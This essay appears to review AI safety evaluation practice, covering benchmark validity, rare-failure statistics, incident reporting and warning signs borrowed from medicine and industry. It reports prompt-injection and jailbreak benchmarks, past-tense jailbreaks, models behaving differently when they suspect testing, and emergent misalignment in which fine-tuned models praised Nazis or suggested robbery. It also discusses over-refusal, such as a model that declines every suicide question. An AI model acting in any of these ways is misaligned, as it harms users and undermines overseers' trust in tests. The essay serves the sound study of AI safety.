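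*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and finds that the companies usually do not explain why strong results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber risks. A developer that uses a test as a screen should be able to say which score would have changed its decision.

### When every model passes the easy test

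A screen provides information only while some models fail it. Once harmless and dangerous models all pass, evaluators call the test saturated, and passing it no longer changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. The developer then has to study every model more closely or find another reason not to.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with its model o3. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and said the first was "reaching saturation". On the other three, o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help beginners make known biological threats, but did not explain what results would have shown that they already could.

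When a model fails to clear the first screen, an expensive study does not always follow. Anthropic reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomous AI research, so the tests could no longer rule out the next level of risk. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Mowshowitz agreed with the release but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

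Anthropic did run a more expensive study of biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a demanding scenario with the model's help. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

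Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision. Without an answer, the expensive study has the same weakness as the saturated tests, because each model can score a little higher than the last without ever changing the decision. Developers can write harder versions of the easy tests, which makes them useful as a screen again for a while, but each new test also needs a threshold.

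### How often people make dangerous requests

A screen sorts models correctly only if its score reflects the property the developer cares about. Researchers distinguish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, from predictive validity, the degree to which its score forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety test measured and which claims the measurement supports. Several studies in 2026 applied these questions to published benchmarks.

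The broadest study, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with fixed prompts or triggers, and only two test for unanticipated risks. Most (166) report mainly the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

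Yu and colleagues propose to adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with request frequencies from WildChat. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, and 0.05% of real queries concerned self-harm, so the adjusted frequency is

0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011

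or about 1 in 90,000 queries. For hate and toxicity the same calculation gives about 1 in 15,000.

Two more results in the paper need correction. It reports failure frequencies of about 1 in 90 for violence and extremism and 1 in 800 for sexual content, but these match the listed refusal rates only if the two categories' shares of real queries are swapped, so it is unclear which category would have more frequent failures. Either way, failure frequencies would differ roughly a thousandfold across categories, even though the refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%.

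This adjustment is easy and would improve many benchmarks, but it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. It also accounts only for how often failures occur. One failure in a conversation about suicide can do more damage than a thousand crude stories, so a developer would still need to weight each kind of failure by severity, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

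### The baseline that always answered "unsafe"

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers used each benchmark's own software to test up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They wanted to see whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

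R-Judge's main score, F1, combines sensitivity, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a sensitivity of 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its score is

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

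Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because correctly recognised safe records don't count directly towards F1. A developer who used F1 as a screen could therefore prefer a program that does no reasoning to one of these models.

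Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly. The program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5, the same as guessing. But balanced accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so models may do well partly because they know more. Recognising a dangerous action takes knowledge, so this is not necessarily a flaw, but a model's score can rise without its behaviour improving.

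The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Among the 18 models with scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm but correctly recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records, the lowest share of all. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, not on whether it refuses. A model that tries to commit fraud and fails can therefore look as safe as one that refuses, which may partly explain the small model's first place.

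Small samples made such comparisons unreliable. With seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the share of safe records recognised, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They calculated that a quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 would have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Developers often compare fewer than seven models.

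The researchers then tested whether safety scores predicted anything that general knowledge did not. None of the three safety scores helped predict how well models completed ordinary customer-service tasks. The sample could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so a moderate connection is still possible. The clearest link was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts, with an adjusted correlation of 0.72. Both measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so a developer could reasonably use one as a rough check on the other, but the result doesn't extend to other kinds of safety.

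### What a HarmBench score combines

HarmBench at first seems to measure something simpler, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency could explain HarmBench results. They used HELM Safety, a public collection of safety scores with four datasets that might measure this tendency. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only on HarmBench, where the average was 67%, did models still differ enough to analyse.

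The researchers had results for 81 models on 398 prompts, and counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks. They analysed these results with item response theory, a method that designers of school examinations use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong refusers from weak ones. If a single tendency explains the results, one value of θ for each model should predict its answers about as well as several values would.

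To check this, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The best version with one tendency typically assigned a probability of about 72% to the true result. A version with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material assigned about 77%. This gap was larger than the variation between repeated trials, which supports the conclusion that HarmBench measures several things at once.

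When a test is used for screening, a high total score can hide a serious weakness. Of the 398 prompts, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical and biological harm. A model that failed all 56 but passed everything else would still score 86%, far above the average. A developer worried about weapons should look at those 56 prompts separately, even though so few prompts give only a rough estimate.

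Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Even with the same overall tendency to refuse, the two companies' models differed on a handful of prompts. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on narrower scores, such as their tendency to refuse copyright requests. The differences therefore probably came largely from combining different behaviours into one overall score, though the companies may also treat particular subjects differently.

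### What benchmark developers say

Published benchmarks may matter less to companies' decisions than these audits suggest. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks in companies and universities. Those in industry said they base important decisions on internal tests, attempts to break the model, user logs and user feedback rather than on published benchmarks. Some did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One thought companies often promote safety benchmarks as public relations, and another worried that these benchmarks give developers false confidence.

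Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, especially since the researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts. But if the practice is widespread, outsiders can learn little from audits of public benchmarks about the tests that companies use as screens. Those tests may be better because they draw on real use, or they may have the same faults, and outside researchers can't easily examine them.

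Some disagreement will remain even in a well-designed test. A participant who worked on mental health said that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. When experts disagree about a label, a grader can only reproduce one side's judgement.

### Refusal rates and single prompts

Anthropic raised similar concerns about its own field in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). The company points out that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It says a safety test should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

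Refusal rates alone can be a misleading measure of safety. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do very well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to direct a person in crisis to help. A model can likewise do well on R-Judge's main score by always giving the same answer. Anthropic recommends counting both harmful answers and needless refusals.

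At least one new public ranking rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces this index, which combines four public tests with the company's own test of common tricks for getting around refusals. A model can no longer rank first by refusing everything, but the HarmBench audit's warning about combined scores still applies because the index adds together five tests.

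Anthropic's other main criticism is of single-message tests, because a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer step by step. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a wealthy partner. Each question may seem harmless, but together they reveal a plan to exploit vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and react to each answer, and the model under test fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

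An earlier Anthropic post, *Protecting well being of users*, shows how much this can change the results. Anthropic tested models on conversations about suicide and self-harm in three ways: with single messages involving clear risk, with longer conversations, and by having the model continue older conversations that real users had begun. The table shows the share of responses that were appropriate.

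| Model | Single messages | Longer conversations | Continued real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The three models scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other on single messages but differed by 55 points on continued real conversations. The second test is deliberately difficult because the model must continue a conversation that has already gone wrong, so Opus 4.1's score of 36% doesn't mean that it responded badly to most users in distress. Even so, a screen based on single messages would have cleared all three models and given developers little reason to run the tests that separated them.

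### Ranking models without measuring risk

Defenders of cheap tests can accept most of these criticisms. A screen works as long as more dangerous models tend to get worse scores, even if the scores don't equal the risk. Stewart and colleagues concede that a combined score can still rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

The ranking would be most useful to a developer that has put one model through an expensive study. If that model passed by a wide margin and the next version does no worse on any of the cheap tests, the developer has some reason not to repeat the study. It needs to know only that the new version is probably no more dangerous than the old one, not how dangerous either is.

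OpenAI has some evidence that such rankings can carry over to real use. *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test exaggerated their misbehaviour. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI does not say how strong this relationship is, which a developer would need to know before relying on it to compare two similar models.

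Rankings seem least reliable when models are close. In Anthropic's self-harm tests, single messages correctly ranked Opus 4.1 last, but put Sonnet 4.5 a tenth of a point above Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 did clearly better in both kinds of conversation. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's difficult prompts predicted the direction of only 7 of 13 substantial changes between successive releases. Most decisions about whether to repeat an expensive study involve successive versions like these.

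A ranking from cheap tests is more useful for noticing a large change than for showing that nothing has changed. Using it to commission additional studies is also safer than using it to cancel them, since an unnecessary study wastes only money. For the rarest severe harms, even this limited use remains unproven. Wang and colleagues compared benchmark scores with other tests, and OpenAI compared them with misbehaviour common enough to count, but neither compared them with serious harm from models in use.

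## The case that the rarest harms are found only in use

Sceptics argue that no test before release, cheap or expensive, can show how often a model will cause the rarest severe harms. They reason that the acceptable rate of catastrophe is too low for any feasible test to confirm, that tests count only the harms somebody thought to define, and that users, tools and attackers change after release. If they are right, developers will learn about the rarest harms only when they occur, and should prepare to notice them early.

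### Failure rates too low to test

The most often quoted safety requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software to a similar standard, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

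They allow one exception, for software that receives few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the wait falls to 16 days. Testers can run a chatbot quickly too, but it receives far more inputs. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion queries a day, and people would accept at most one catastrophe in ten years, or 3.65 trillion queries. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 11 trillion trials without a catastrophe, equal to 30 years of traffic. In general, the test has to be three times as large as the amount of use in which one failure would be acceptable.

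Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the failure rate per mile and C the desired confidence, the number of miles a car has to drive without a failure is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than human drivers do, a developer would need

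n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The table also shows the formula's results for less severe outcomes. Its figures are based on 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
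| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These are minimum figures, because real cars will have some accidents during the test. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years.

Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, replied on a mailing list that developers could count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) argues in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, so about a million miles might be enough. This sensibly shortens the test if the share of crashes that are fatal is the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. Drug regulators make a similar inference when they use Hy's law to predict rare liver failures from less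 severe liver injuries. Whether the same kind of inference works for AI models is a separate empirical question.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a forecast. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. Applied to queries, the formula gives a model with 1,000 clean trials about a one in a million chance of answering a billion queries without a failure. This is too pessimistic for some failures, because the formula assumes that every model eventually fails. But a developer who wants to claim a better chance needs evidence beyond the test.

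### Repairs, track records and layers of safeguards

Developers fix failures as well as count them, and one might hope that a record of steady improvement would justify confidence in the final version.

Butler and Finelli studied a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for aircraft. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the common faults appear first and each remaining one is harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same pattern in a military command system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

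A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the clean record from before the repair no longer fully applies. This is probably a greater problem for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer who changes a few lines can often see what depends on them, but further training can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

A developer can also appeal to its previous models. Suppose that eight earlier models, built in the same way, all turned out to be free of a particular failure. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula for the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts:

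(n + 1) / (n + 2) = 9/10

Safety engineers have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a modest claim like this with test results. The evaluator claims only to be 90% sure that the model never fails in this way. For the remaining 10%, they assume whichever failure rate x gives the worst final answer. After n clean trials, the chance that the next query causes a failure is

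0.1 × x(1 − x)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^n)

The worst x is about 1/n, since a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the test and a much lower one would matter less. With 1,000 clean trials, the result is about 1 in 25,000. Littlewood and Strigini's forecast, which doesn't use the track record, is about 1 in 1,000.

This 25-fold improvement helps, but the developer would still need about 39 billion clean trials to support a failure rate of one in a trillion queries. The track record is also hard to establish. The developer would have had to watch the eight earlier models in use for a long time to know they were free of the failure, and AI companies change their methods from one model to the next. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with other evidence raises confidence, but not dramatically.

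Developers could also build the system in layers. If a model wrongly answers 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests, a separate filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful answers, and the two fail independently, both should fail together only once in 100 million dangerous requests. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams each wrote their own version of the same program. Running the versions side by side increased reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for every version.

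A bridge builder can apply heavier loads and see how close the bridge comes to breaking. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 that ordinary software usually has no comparable measure of stress. A language model's elicitation probabilities give testers a partial measure, but only for failures that somebody has already defined.

### Harms that nobody defined

A developer can write test prompts for bomb recipes because everybody knows that such recipes are dangerous, but there are no prompts or grading instructions for a harm that nobody has imagined. Such a failure could be common and still leave every test score unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that hardly any safety benchmarks test for such harms.

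Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. They give three reasons for it: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail.

One study that Bengio and colleagues rely on is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers trained models to sound warmer, using instructions to rewrite answers in the tone of a trusted friend, reassuring users and validating their feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. According to Bengio and colleagues, the warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe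 medical advice. Their benchmark scores remained similar to those of more reliable models.

Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment. The study supports a narrower conclusion, because the researchers found the errors in an experiment, without waiting for users to suffer from them. Standard benchmarks missed the problem, and the developer did not suspect that warmth might make models less reliable, but people who did suspect it could design a test for it.

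In the other main study, which was medical, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Bengio and colleagues report that it covered more than 300,000 real interactions. The study is evidence that high scores do not rule out harm, but it does not show how often harm occurs, because that figure is the total number of interactions, not the number of unsafe answers.

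Defenders of testing can reply that open-ended searches do not need a complete list of harms. The audit of replayed ChatGPT conversations found calculator hacking this way, though only in hindsight.

These searches weaken the sceptics' second premise without refuting it. An auditor must both find the failure and recognise it as harmful. Anyone who checks a false statement about a web search can see that it is wrong, but advice that slowly makes a lonely person more isolated may look kind in each conversation. Bengio and colleagues also warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low. The results of such searches vary with who takes part, their instructions, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use.

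### What changes after release

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can crash often at one site and rarely at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. When test inputs represented real use, engineers had made predictions that later proved accurate.

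A developer can make its test inputs resemble today's use, for example by replaying recent conversations, but that use may change by next year. A company might connect its payment system to a chatbot that previously only wrote text. A mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence could then send money to the wrong person, even though the model had not changed. Other companies build products on the model, so its developer may not know about every such connection.

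Attackers change their behaviour in response to the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that people could get around some models' refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Once someone shares such a trick, a method that nobody used during testing can become common within days.

This premise is a better argument against relying on old test results than against testing itself. A developer can repeat its tests when it adds a tool or learns of a new trick. But it can test only for changes it knows about, and it often learns of them because something has gone wrong.

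### How drug regulators find rare reactions

Drug regulators face the same problem and deal with it partly by continuing to collect evidence after approval. Companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people. If 3,000 patients take it without a particular reaction, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the reaction's frequency. A trial of that size has a 74% chance of including no cases of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have that reaction.

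Even one case in the trial would prove little, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. Trials also often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, so a larger trial could still miss a reaction that occurs mainly in those groups.

After approval, doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected reactions to a regulator. The regulator then looks for combinations of drug and illness that appear more often than expected. Suppose it has 500 reports about a new drug, of which 10 concern liver failure, and a million reports about other drugs, of which 2,000 concern liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

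(10 / 500) / (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10

Liver failure is ten times as prominent in reports about the new drug. This gives the regulator a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the drug causes liver failure. The regulator may eventually add a warning or withdraw the drug.

Harms are easiest to notice in use when they are otherwise very unusual. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects partly because babies are so rarely born with such severely shortened limbs. They would have found it much harder to notice a drug that made heart attacks slightly more common. Similarly, a new and bizarre kind of harm from a chatbot would stand out, while a small increase in ordinary fraud might not.

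### A reporting system for AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a system of this kind for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Developers and the people and companies that use their models would submit structured reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour, which the government would use to identify new risks and adapt its rules. The researchers argue that the system has to give people a reason to report, remain affordable as reports increase, and fit into existing government infrastructure.

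*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, says that governments could start with a small reporting system and expand it without a large new agency. It compares the present with the early years of social media, when companies did not have to report harms systematically and policymakers reacted only after crises. The brief also argues that reports would let governments regulate only where they find an actual gap, which might appeal to people who worry about premature rules.

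Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and pesticides. They found that a reporting system can seldom be used for both learning and punishment. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet. The American aviation regulator has NASA run its voluntary reporting system because NASA does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity. For AI, this suggests one confidential channel for engineers who want to share mistakes and a separate legal duty to report serious harm.

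Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, as the pesticide system does from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. They mention a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with the help of AI. The victim, a bank and the police could all know about such a crime before the developer does. Some developers do not yet offer users or the public any way to report harm.

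### Which reporting duties exist

In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

China's 2023 rules require companies to let users report problems and require the companies to report illegal content to the government. These reports could reveal some dangerous failures, but illegal content is not the same category as serious harm.

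Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to report serious incidents to national regulators. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

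California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It also gives the public a way to report them. The law focuses on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so a chatbot could harm many individual users without triggering a report. New York's RAISE Act will add its own duties when it takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

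Elsewhere, the public record depends largely on voluntary databases such as the AI Incident Database, which publish cases that anyone can submit. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but find that they often lack the details needed to learn from a case. Few companies contribute, and most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

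The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

If a regulator receives 20 reports of harm from a model, it cannot calculate the harm rate without knowing how many conversations the model has had and what share of harms people report. If the model has had a billion conversations and people report every harm, the rate is 1 in 50 million conversations. If they report one harm in 20, it is 1 in 2.5 million.

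Under-reporting can be severe even when a harm is easy to recognise. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported car crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382, so about half go unreported. Harms from AI can be harder to recognise than a crash. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never connect it with a later illness, and a fraud victim may not know that the criminal used AI. People may also stay silent because they are ashamed of what they asked, and companies may do so because they fear lawsuits.

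The share of harms that people report can also change. After a widely publicised case, more people may recognise what happened to them and report it, so the number of reports can rise while the harm rate stays the same. A regulator could then wrongly take the rise as evidence that a new model is more dangerous.

Comparing models' rates of reported harm requires knowing how much people use each one. If one model has 40 reports and another has 10, but people use the first ten times as much, the first model's reporting rate is less than half the second's. Usage should be easier to measure for AI than for drugs. A regulator may have to estimate how many people take a medicine, but a developer that runs its own model can count every conversation, and a government could require that count along with the reports. Models that people download and run themselves are an exception, because nobody can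 count their uses reliably.

Developers can also search their traffic automatically for harms that nobody reports, but such detectors make mistakes of their own.

The most serious problem with the proposal is that somebody usually has to suffer the harm first, and better reporting would not change that. A regulator can withdraw a drug after ten deaths and prevent the next thousand, but if a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first report may come too late. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its parameters.

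Near misses can provide evidence about a catastrophe before one happens, but only if the catastrophe is likely to follow the same path. Wei and Heim count an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, even if it did not. When an agent tries to delete a hospital's records and fails because it lacks permission, its developer gets a warning with little harm done.

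## Whether common mild failures predict rare severe ones

The mild failures that cheap tests count, like near misses, can help predict a catastrophe only if they share its causes. A developer might hope that a chatbot that seldom insults people or invents facts will also seldom help somebody plan an attack. Doctors and safety engineers have relied on similar links between mild and severe events for decades, with mixed results.

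### A blood test that warns of fatal liver injury

Hy's law lets a drug company estimate the risk of liver failure from a trial in which no patient had liver failure. FDA's guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) explains how companies should look for signs of this risk, and defines severe injury as irreversible liver failure that kills the patient or requires a transplant.

The rule uses blood levels of ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, and bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes from the blood. A patient is a Hy's law case if ALT is more than three times the upper limit of normal, bilirubin is more than twice its own upper limit, and doctors have ruled out other explanations such as hepatitis or a blocked bile duct. According to an appendix to the *Scientific opinion on the safety of green tea catechins*, a European food safety review, severe injuries occur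 at roughly a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases.

Hy's law works because a healthy liver can remove far more bilirubin than it needs to. Bilirubin builds up only once the drug has damaged much of the liver, and some patients with that much damage never recover. The warning sign is therefore an earlier stage of the fatal injury. *Biomarkers in DILI* notes that a high ALT alone is more common but has little predictive value. Most patients who meet Hy's law recover fully, so it poorly predicts any one patient's outcome. It is still useful for judging a drug, because the ratio of ten to one already allows for the patients who recover.

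Troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, shows how this works. The *Warning from Rezulin package liner* reports that in the North American trials, 48 of 2,510 patients on the drug (1.9%) had an ALT above three times the limit, compared with 3 of 475 on a placebo (0.6%). Two of the patients on the drug developed jaundice, the yellowing that high bilirubin causes. If both were Hy's law cases, the estimated rate of severe injury is

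(2 / 2,510) × (1 / 10) ≈ 1 in 12,500

At that rate, a trial of this size has an 82% chance of including no liver failure. The warning proved correct. The same label lists very rare cases of liver failure that led to death or a transplant, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in the United States in 2000. But the estimate was rough, because two cases are consistent with a rate of severe injury anywhere from about 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 100,000.

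Hy's law also strengthens a clean result. If a trial of 3,000 patients has no Hy's law cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on their frequency, and hence about 1 in 10,000 on severe injury. In general, if a warning sign is r times as common as the harm, n trials without the sign give an upper bound on the harm of

3 / (r × n)

Testing for a sign ten times as common as the harm is therefore as informative as testing for the harm itself in a trial ten times as large. To use a test of 30,000 prompts to rule out an AI harm that occurs once in a billion queries, a developer would need a sign 100,000 times as common as the harm, and would have to know that ratio.

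### Heinrich's accident triangle

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich used insurance records to argue that minor accidents are warning signs of major ones. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that, of the 550,000 accidents behind his claim, 1,666 caused death or major injury, 48,334 caused minor injury and the rest caused none, a ratio of about 1:29:300.

Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones too. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* explains that this assumes both have similar risk factors. Some people also treat the ratio of minor to major accidents as a law of nature. For example, the sand casting study infers from a single explosion that 29 minor accidents and 300 harmless ones lie behind it.

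*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian hospitals, points out that Heinrich's "law" was only an estimate. More than 30 years later, Frank Bird analysed 1,753,498 accidents. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* describes his version of the triangle, which has 10 minor injuries for each major one instead of Heinrich's 29. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but a manager who used the wrong ratio to predict major injuries from minor ones would be off by a factor of about three.

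Even a stable ratio would not prove that preventing minor accidents saves lives. Suppose a factory has 290 minor and 10 major injuries a year, which matches Heinrich's ratio. Slips cause 280 of the minor injuries and 1 of the major ones, and gas leaks cause the rest. Non-slip floors that prevented every slip would reduce minor injuries by 97% but major injuries by only 10%.

Something similar happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken declining personal injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. One disaster doesn't show how often this happens. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites both critics of the triangle and a statistical study that supports it for workplace accidents. The triangle is probably most reliable within one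 kind of accident. Whether a fall from a ladder causes a bruise or a death is partly luck, so fewer falls should mean fewer deaths.

A useful warning sign must therefore share a cause with the harm and occur in a known, stable ratio to it. That ratio must also stay the same when people try to improve the test score. If a company added something to its drug that lowered bilirubin without protecting the liver, the blood tests would look better but just as many patients would die. AI developers run this risk whenever they train a model not to make the mistakes their tests detect.

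### Narrow bad training and broad bad behaviour

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues provides the best evidence that mild and severe misbehaviour in AI models can share a cause. The researchers further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

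*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code also lowered alignment scores in GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models.

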